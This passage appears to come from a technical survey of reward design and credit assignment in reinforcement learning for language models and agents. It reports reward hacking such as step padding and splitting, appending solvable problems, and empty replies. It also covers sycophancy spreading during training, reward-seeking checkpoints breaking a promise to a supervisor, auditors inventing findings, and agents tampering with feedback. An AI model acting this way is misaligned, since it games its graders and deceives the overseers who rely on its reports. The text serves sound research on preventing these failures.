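Kang and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 41.8% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Training on example episodes, some of them about safety, raised this to 49.7%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion then raised it to 54.2%. They ran ablations on the example episodes but not on the division by $T$, so we can't attribute the last gain of 4.5 points to that division.

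## When do finer rewards make a model worse?

When step scores are summed, a policy can raise its reward by adding easy steps to a wrong solution. Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a wrong solution at 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, for a total of 1.0. If the policy first restates the problem in two trivial steps that also score 0.9, the total rises to 2.8. The minimum stays at −0.8 however many easy steps the policy adds. The average is only a partial defence, since it still rises from 0.33 to 0.56. *rePIRL* (2026) nevertheless uses the average instead of the total when training its process reward model, to limit reward hacking.

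Rewarding the share of correct steps has a similar weakness. A solution with three correct steps out of four scores 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into eleven smaller ones raises the score to 11 out of 12, or 0.92. Merging all four steps into one raises it to 1, but only if the judge misses the error. Padding and splitting work even when the judge scores every step correctly.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that training on a PRM can lead a model to exploit the reward in this way, by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposed two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the steps in the first example would earn 0, 0 and −1.3, and padding would earn nothing. The other rewards only the difference between adjacent scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the total,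 as in potential-based shaping.

Rewarding differences between steps can also bring back the sparse signal that step rewards were supposed to replace. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards the change in average accuracy from one step to the next, but found that this change is zero at most steps. The method therefore gives each step part of any change in accuracy that occurs within a limited number of later steps.

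### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* blames the sum for most of the hacking and replaces it. The paper's method, PURE, credits each step up to the worst one with the minimum of its own and later scores instead of their sum, and gives the steps after the worst one nothing. For the padded solution above, before subtracting a baseline, the two rules give:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
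|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Restates it again | 0.9 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| Correct step | 0.9 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Correct step | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Wrong step | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The sum reinforces the first restatement most and penalizes only the error, so the policy learns to write more preamble and less solution. In one answer from actual training, three opening "thinking" steps received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit.

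PURE implements the minimum by changing the scores before the usual summation:

$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is small, the worst step gets almost all the weight, so the weighted sum of the step scores is close to the lowest score.

The experiments trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM based on the human labels in PRM800K. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at step 25, even when the policy also received rewards for right answers. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum was much more stable. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

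| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Right answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus right answers on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

*Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3 for the PRM on the 7B math model, but the five underlying scores average 48.3, which ties it with rewarding right answers. The PRM trained faster, reaching the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps. Combining the two rewards did best on all three models, but on the 7B math model nearly all of the lead comes from one competition, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and both other methods scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks it led by less than a point.

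These scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. With the PRM alone, verified accuracy fell sharply from step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The minimum cannot prevent this, because a reply with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether a solution follows. *Stop Summation* reports this failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Rewards for right answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent it.

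The baseline caused another reward hack. An early version subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step. If that average is 0.2, a five-step answer loses 1.0 in total, while a one-step answer loses only 0.2. The policy therefore stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps and produced whole solutions as a single step. Computing the baseline over tokens removed the incentive.

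Rewarding correct answers does not fully prevent collapse either. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined answer rewards with doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and highly repetitive responses had first appeared among those the answer checker marked correct. Both the checker and the PRM missed the repetition. Giving responses flagged by a repetition detector a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the detector could not catch.

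### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) encountered both kinds of step-count hacking in *ScalePRM*. Their judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, writes out reasons before marking each step correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it on labels from a larger model, which checked each solution 16 times, with a majority vote deciding the label for each step. They then used the judge to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO.

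One reward combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepts the solution. The policy learned to break simple arithmetic into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 after another 190 updates. Splitting raises a wrong solution's reward only from 0.30 to 0.37 when 3 of 4 correct steps becomes 11 of 12, but GRPO's normalization magnifies this gain. If four attempts are all wrong and one has split its steps, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success would.

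Another reward gave each step $+1/K$ if it was correct and $-1/K$ if not, where $K$ is the number of steps. Three correct steps out of four add up to 0.5, while a single correct step earns 1. The policy put entire solutions inside one pair of step markers. The judge tried to split the text into parts on its own and usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

A third method, selective advantage, starts from the advantage computed from the verdict and sets it to zero on steps where the judge disagrees with the verdict. It therefore doesn't penalize correct steps in a rejected solution or reinforce wrong steps in an accepted one. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions again grew longer. The judge found few errors in very long solutions, so the filter stopped having much effect.

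The worst failure occurred with a single verdict per answer rather than rewards for each step, so coarser credit would not have prevented it. When Rahman and colleagues placed no restrictions on format, the policy attempted the problem and then appended a different problem that it could solve. The judge accepted the response, and training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, prevented the failure.

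With these restrictions, training on the judge's verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The lead remained when accuracy was averaged over 16 answers per problem, at about 45% against 41%. This is good evidence that a learned judge can be a useful training reward, but not that finer credit helps, because both methods gave every token in an answer the same advantage. The judge also passes on knowledge from the larger model that labelled its data.

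The comparison of units used only MATH-500 and two AIME contests. Selective advantage averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 41.2% for the $1/K$ reward. The reward based on the share of correct steps did worst. Step judgements therefore helped most as a filter on a verdict, but a gap of three points is weak evidence because each AIME contest has only 30 problems.

### One agent trained at three levels

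For agents, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared signals for episodes, turns and tokens by training Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for validation. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work:

- Content Selection: choose the shots.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
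- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and stops.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the video.

The agent has a shell and eight media tools, and may take up to 100 turns. The outcome reward ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on what the agent delivers. A missing or invalid result gets 0. A program compares the agent's selections and their order with the released trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies part of the Rough Cut score and all of the Fine Cut score.

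For turn rewards, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn as −1, 0 or +1. Averaging three such judgements gives $r_{i,t}$ for turn $t$ of attempt $i$, and the turn's advantage is

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at turn $t$ across attempts at the same task. One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. In another, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then faded to zero by update 30. Two runs used on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information provides a target for every token. All runs lasted 50 updates.

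| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Turns | Cut off by a limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 42 | 1.5 |
| Outcome rewards | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45 | 0.3 |
| Plus turn rewards, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82 | 44.1 |
| Plus turn rewards, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 57 | 6.2 |
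| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 12 | 0.0 |

Each of the five results comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same random seed. Zhao and colleagues evaluated every final model four times, but that measures only the variation from sampling answers, not the variation between training runs. The run with the fading weight also started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, and they chose when to fade the weight after looking at the fixed run's curves. Its lead of 0.034 over outcome rewards may therefore be partly due to chance and to a well-timed schedule, though the large failures are harder to explain by chance.

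### Why the turn reward rose while the results fell

With a fixed weight, the turn reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before delivering anything. It made 166 tool calls per episode, three times as many as with outcome rewards alone. It scored 0.482 on Content Selection, about the same as the 0.478 it would have scored by selecting every shot.

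Padding does not explain this, because lengthening an episode does not by itself increase its extra credit. Each turn's extra credit depends only on that turn's score, not on the sum of later scores, and the score is relative to other attempts at the same turn.

The judging rules offer a better explanation. A turn scores +1 for new, relevant information and 0 for routine file operations or for a valid output file alone. Suppose that at turn 30, the agent looks at new footage in four of eight attempts, scoring +1, and writes down its result in the other four, scoring 0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the turns that inspect footage get about +0.47 and the turns that finish the job get about −0.47. A substantive edit can also score +1, so finishing does not always score lower. But the agent can nearly always find another frame to look at, and the rules penalize repetition only in narrow cases, such as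 when the same shell command produces the same output three turns in a row.

The outcome reward penalizes an episode that delivers nothing, but it spreads the penalty over every turn and does not single out the failure to stop. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes the same failure in a web agent that received separate rewards for each step. The agent kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form.

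Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspection and reflection helped at first and did harm only once the agent overused them. The fading run fits this explanation. The agent in that run kept most of the extra inspection, viewing 130 frames per episode against 84 with outcome rewards alone, but hit a limit in only 6% of episodes. It also wrote the longest reasoning of any run, although the turn judge never saw the agent's separate reasoning text.

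### Why the longest tasks gained most

Fading turn rewards raised the Fine Cut score by 45%, from 0.201 to 0.293. The score rose 10% on Narrative Sequencing and fell slightly on the other two types. Fine Cut episodes averaged 65 turns with outcome rewards, while the other types averaged 32 to 38.

Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the untrained model's episodes. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash label every turn as positive, neutral or negative, and measured how evenly each episode mixed good and bad turns:

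$$\text{mixing}=\frac{2\min(n_+,n_-)}{n_++n_-}$$

The measure is 0 if the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad, and 1 if good and bad turns are equally common. Fine Cut scored 0.65, and the other types scored 0.30 to 0.39. Outcome rewards cannot separate good turns from bad ones, so on Fine Cut they reinforce more bad turns along with the good ones, which leaves more for separate turn scores to correct.

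Length also explains why even the fixed weight helped on Fine Cut. The fixed-weight run took about 85 turns on every task type except Content Selection, where it took 70. On Rough Cut, this was more than twice as many turns as with outcome rewards alone. The habit of working longer did less damage on Fine Cut, where the untrained model had already needed 87 turns.

The four types differ in more than length, though. Fine Cut is the only one scored entirely by a language model, and the turn judge belongs to the same Gemini family as the outcome judge, so the two may share preferences. The turn judge also produced the labels used to compute the mixing measure. Fine Cut started from the lowest score, which makes a gain of 0.09 look large as a percentage. A test that varied the length of one kind of task would be more convincing.

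### A target for every token

On-policy self-distillation gives the densest signal of the three, and it did worst. The model under training, the student, works on a task as usual. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same text plus private information that the student never sees. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's by minimizing

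$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token and $p$ is the student's. There is no reward at all.

When the private information was the reference answer, the student barely changed. The teacher's predictions differed little from the student's, and the gradient was about a third as large as with outcome rewards. The 5% of turns with the most disagreement accounted for 47% of the total disagreement but only 18% of the tokens, so averaging over all tokens may have diluted the useful part.

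In the other version, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the conversation before each turn and suggested the next action to the teacher. Disagreement per token was about 15 times as large, and the student collapsed. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, it stopped after 12 turns on average, and in a third of episodes it never looked at an image. A plausible reason is that the teacher had little need to reason or look once it was given the next action, so the student learned to skip both, even though it received no suggestions itself.

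Zhao and colleagues did not establish the cause, and these runs used one attempt per task where the others used eight. Still, the result qualifies the claim in *What Broke & Why* that on-policy distillation with a valid teacher is a process reward that a policy cannot game, because there is no learned scorer. The student here became useless while following its target closely and without gaming anything, so much depends on whether the teacher is valid. Disagreement with the teacher was also a poor guide to quality. Across 800 training episodes, its correlation with the outcome reward was −0.17 for reference answers and almost exactly zero for suggestions.

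### Comparing the remedies

No study here tests all the remedies on the same task, but each suits a different fault. Using the minimum step reward stops a policy from making up for a bad step with easy ones. It would do little for the trailer agent, whose extra turns kept it from finishing but were not bad in themselves.

A developer who fades out the turn judge's weight doesn't need to diagnose the hack, because all of the judge's influence eventually disappears. But the developer has to guess when to fade it. If the weight fades too late, the policy will have learned habits that outcome rewards must then undo, and if it fades too early, the policy loses the benefit of the judge's feedback.

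Milestones limit how often an agent can collect the finer reward. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents that operate a phone. When an agent first succeeds at a task, a language model reads the run and lists its key actions as milestones, such as clicking the search button. The model updates the list when the agent finds a better route. On later attempts, the agent gets a bonus for reaching each milestone in order, so it cannot collect the same bonus twice. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

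| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Process reward from a model | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Milestones and outcome | 44.0 | 61.1 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where success rates were 19.0% with milestones, 14.3% for the untrained model and 9.5% with outcome rewards. Those rates correspond to four, three and two solved tasks out of 21, so they provide very little evidence, and the overall results are more informative.

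They also gradually reduced the milestone reward, but keeping it at full strength did no harm and slightly improved the score on MobileMiniWob++. The trailer agent did much worse with a constant weight, probably because milestones run out but there is almost always new footage to inspect.

These milestones are less verifiable than the name suggests. The system compares a description of the agent's action with the text of the next milestone, so a click that had no effect might still match. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the state of the system instead. In failed episodes, every turn, even one on which the agent does nothing useful, also receives a base reward equal to the share of milestones reached. Removing that base reward lowered performance more than any other change, so it helps learning, but it also rewards an agent for idling after it has made some progress. If the agent never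 succeeds at a task, there is no successful run to draw milestones from.

The remaining remedy ties the finer reward to the outcome. *Stop Summation* adds the two rewards, so a wrong answer with high step scores can still receive more than a right one. A gate avoids this by giving the finer reward only when the outcome is right. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compared versions with and without a gate. Without one, the policy kept the required response layout but wrote almost no reasoning in it. The authors chose the strictest gate, which gives the finer reward only when a test exposes the bug and the model has also predicted the results correctly.

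A strict gate can leave a model early in training with nothing to learn from, because if every attempt fails, every reward is zero. *What Broke & Why* therefore gates only the rewards for secondary goals such as efficiency, and does so loosely at first. It rewards safety, correct structure and verified progress even in failed attempts.

A gate can keep right answers scoring above wrong ones and still give a less accurate model a higher average reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to compare two responses and explain its choice. A wrong choice scored 0 and a right one scored 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the judge's criticisms resembled a person's. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always gets the full bonus when right would average 1.2, while one that is right 80% of the time and never gets the bonus would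 average 0.8.

In long runs, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the judge had learned to repeat the same criticism. To stop this, Wang and colleagues told the model that compares the criticisms to check for repeated arguments first. An earlier version had measured only how many of the person's points the judge covered, and the judge responded by listing far too many criticisms. If a person made three points, ten criticisms that included all three would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues switched to a score that also counts irrelevant criticisms, which gives the same list 0.46, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus.

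## What else is reinforced when a whole answer is rewarded?

Training can reinforce a habit that the grader doesn't assess, even if the grader is right about every answer. When GRPO gives every token of a correct response the same advantage, it reinforces a compliment to the user as much as the calculation that produced the answer. If compliments are more common in correct answers than in wrong ones, they become more common overall.

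In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) define a hitchhiking trait as one that the reward does not explicitly target but that training makes more or less common. They compare this to breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

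### The Price equation

Let $s_t(x,a)$ score how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows a trait at training step $t$, for instance 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score over the answers the model would give. One update changes the probability of each answer by a factor

$$\omega_t(x,a)=\frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega_t$ over the old answers is 1. Reweighting the old answers by $\omega_t$ gives the new trait level, $T_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}]$. Writing $s_{t+1}$ as $s_t+\Delta s_t$ and subtracting the old level gives

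$$\Delta T_t=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t]-\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]+\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]=\operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

The last step works because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and $\omega_t$ averages 1. The result is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The covariance term is called selection, and it is positive when training reinforces the answers that have the trait. The other term, transmission, measures how the same text's score changes. It is zero for flattery, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

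Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. One update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Flattering and wrong | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Plain and correct | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
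| Plain and wrong | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52%, and the covariance is 0.52 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.02. If later updates also distinguish only between correct and wrong answers, the share will level off at 60%, because 60% of the correct answers are flattering.

The covariance is with reinforcement rather than reward, because GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt. If a model flatters mostly on easy questions, its flattering answers will be correct more often overall, but flattery gains no advantage from this among attempts at the same question. A habit that appears in every answer can't be selected either, because it doesn't vary between answers.

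### A lookup table and a model that copies hints

Soubki and colleagues first trained a policy that is just a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of earning a reward. The trait is a fixed label that correlates with quality but does not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation necessarily reproduced each curve exactly, because it is an identity when the trait score is fixed.

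The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in a control condition, each training prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

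Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by showing the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, then subtracted how often it chose that same option when the hint suggested another wrong one. The result is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

When hints were correct 75 or 90% of the time, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. At 50%, one run did. At 10 and 25%, and without hints, the runs ended up following almost no wrong hints. The control runs learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of the questions correctly when no hint was shown.

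Here a correct grader clearly produced an unwanted habit, but copying hints differs from a fox's floppy ears because it spread by causing correct answers during training. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is correct 75% of the time earns more reward. Copying counts as a hitchhiker under the definition only because the reward formula doesn't include hints. The split between runs suggests that much depends on whether a model first learns to copy or to calculate, since calculating makes most hints useless.

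Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the Price estimate differed from the measured change by less than 0.016. This shows that about a thousand sampled answers per prompt version are enough to track a trait. The equation can't predict the change in advance, because computing $\omega_t$ requires the updated model.

### Traits inside the network

The same method can track traits that don't appear in the text. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school math problems and examined its 12th layer with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features. They followed 15 features in three runs of 20 updates. Before training, five of these had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five had almost none.

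They first trained only the layers after the 12th, so the same text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero. Positively correlated features generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. Most of the change came within the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes per update correlated at 0.98.

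When Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, transmission mattered too. Its average size was 55% of the average observed change for the five positively correlated features, compared with 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature became less active overall even though training favoured the answers that contained it. Between the start and the third update, selection added about 0.10 to its level, but changes in the network's response to the same text subtracted about 0.15. A developer who tracked only the total would have concluded that training selected against this feature. The researchers did not work out what any of the features mean, so the experiment provides little evidence about which internal traits are harmful.

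One suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an unwanted trait appears. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.2 would at first be enough to cancel the advantage of flattery, because flattering answers would then earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, the same as plain ones. But the developer has to know about the trait and be able to detect it. The penalty also lowers the credit for the correct calculation in a flattering answer.

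### When two habits earn the same reward

A habit can spread even if it is no more closely linked to success than its alternative. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model that chooses among a few complete ways of responding. Each option's raw score changes in proportion to its advantage times its probability. Suppose the model gives a correct answer with a compliment 30% of the time, a correct answer without one 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Both kinds of correct answer have an advantage of 0.6, but the update is 0.18 for the one with a compliment and 0.06 for the one without. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the ratio of their probabilities from 3 to about 3.4, and the ratio keeps growing.

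The starting mix can even temporarily outweigh a difference in reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to work honestly, but the hack takes over with enough further training.

Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove that language models behave this way. One reason for doubt is that a language model writes the compliment and the calculation in separate tokens. If the compliment doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, the training updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average, so it can become more common only by chance.

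Chance can still reinforce a trait that has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose one of four attempts is correct and also flatters the user, and one of the three wrong attempts flatters too. The flattering answers then receive a total credit of +1.15 and the plain ones −1.15. Another group may push the other way, but the policy has already changed by then. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different habits, and they differed more when batches were small and the learning rate was high.

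### Reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is one of the most worrying habits that might spread this way. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that, instead of what its developers or users want. During training the two usually coincide, so developers can't use the reward to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that means to do what they intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believes those preferences are. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which state that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents that state the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it was told the grader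 prefers, the model sides with graders over users. The documents have to state both preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as the run went on, while its choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four evaluations they examined most closely, and the results were mixed on the other two.

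In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
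|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one measure of coding style, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Training that rewards cheating may therefore teach models to follow the grader's preferences more generally, though the size of the effect varies between models.

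The growth during o3's training may not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

A toy model in the post *Physics of RL* may explain such differences. It labels each attempt as reward-seeking or not and tracks how well each approach performs, how fast it improves and how much of it carries over to other tasks. On a single task, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves fast enough to catch up. Unlike a trick specific to one task, thinking about the grader can help on almost any task. If reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the alternatives, adding more varied tasks eventually makes it dominate, even if it was very rare at the start. The model assumes that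 skill gained in one approach never helps the other, which the post calls unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this line of work into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

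### Would finer credit slow the spread?

Soubki and colleagues always gave each response a single advantage, and Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints of one run. The two toy models treat a complete attempt as one choice. None of this work varied the unit of credit, so the idea that finer units would slow hitchhiking is an inference.

The inference is sound for habits that spread by chance. If a compliment comes after the final answer, it can no longer affect the reward, so an accurate critic would give it an advantage of zero instead of the +1.15 it got by chance in the group of four.

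Finer credit helps less with habits that are really linked to success. Suppose the model in the first example adds its compliment at the end, after 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Even if the compliment gets no credit, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% raises the rate of flattery from 50% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, as before. If the compliment comes first, and answers that begin with one succeed 60% of the time, an accurate critic gives it +0.1 because it predicts success. Similarly, a finer signal based on correctness would reinforce hint-copying more precisely.

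Stopping these habits requires feedback on more than the outcome, such as a judge that lowers the score for the compliment. A judge that scores each step could do this without reducing the credit for the calculation. It would help less against reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker's individual steps may all be good.

But a judge can have biases, and training reinforces those too. If a step judge scores flattering sentences slightly higher, flattery won't level off at 60%, because the judge will keep rewarding it after every answer is correct. The trailer-editing agent learned to keep inspecting footage in the same way, because its judge rewarded it for doing so.

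Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a similar problem while training a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When rewards scored one investigation at a time, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden behaviours to keep false alarms rare. Their judge scored whole investigations, so coarse credit doesn't protect against a biased judge either. But a step judge with the same bias could reward the behaviour it favours at every turn.

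## Can short-horizon training prevent multi-step reward hacking?

Giving each turn its own score does not stop an agent from preparing a hack, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a turn with the rewards that come after it. In the running example, a judge might give a very low score to the edit that weakens the test, but the later reward for passing can still outweigh that score if the edit makes a pass likely enough. Some researchers therefore propose shortening the optimization horizon, so that training credits the edit only with the judge's score.

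Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of this proposal in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, as they define it, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief and gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would earn it alone. The weakened test is an example of the multi-step kind, because the edit earns nothing until the agent submits code that the test should have rejected.

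A step in this sense ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so for a language agent it is usually a turn. Whether a hack counts as multi-step therefore depends on how the developer defines a step. If the whole episode were one step, the same sabotage would be a single-step hack.

### Approval instead of outcomes

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent picks the action it expects a human overseer to rate highest after careful thought, even if another action would have better results. A clever plan therefore earns no approval if the overseer can't see its merits. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm this way. He thought careless ratings would produce a careless agent, but not one that pursued a slightly wrong goal against its users' wishes.

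In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent read its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it could also push. The blocks showed the true reward in ordinary training and an approval score for the agent's action in myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate feedback. A network that had already learned the task from the true reward stood in for the human overseer.

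Decoupled approval goes one step further. At each moment the policy samples two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them and receives approval for the other, and the update applies only to the action it asked about. Suppose the executed action disturbs the blocks and adds $c$ to the score. If $k$ is the other action and $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

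The tampering drops out for the same reason that a baseline does: $c$ does not depend on the action whose probability the update changes.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
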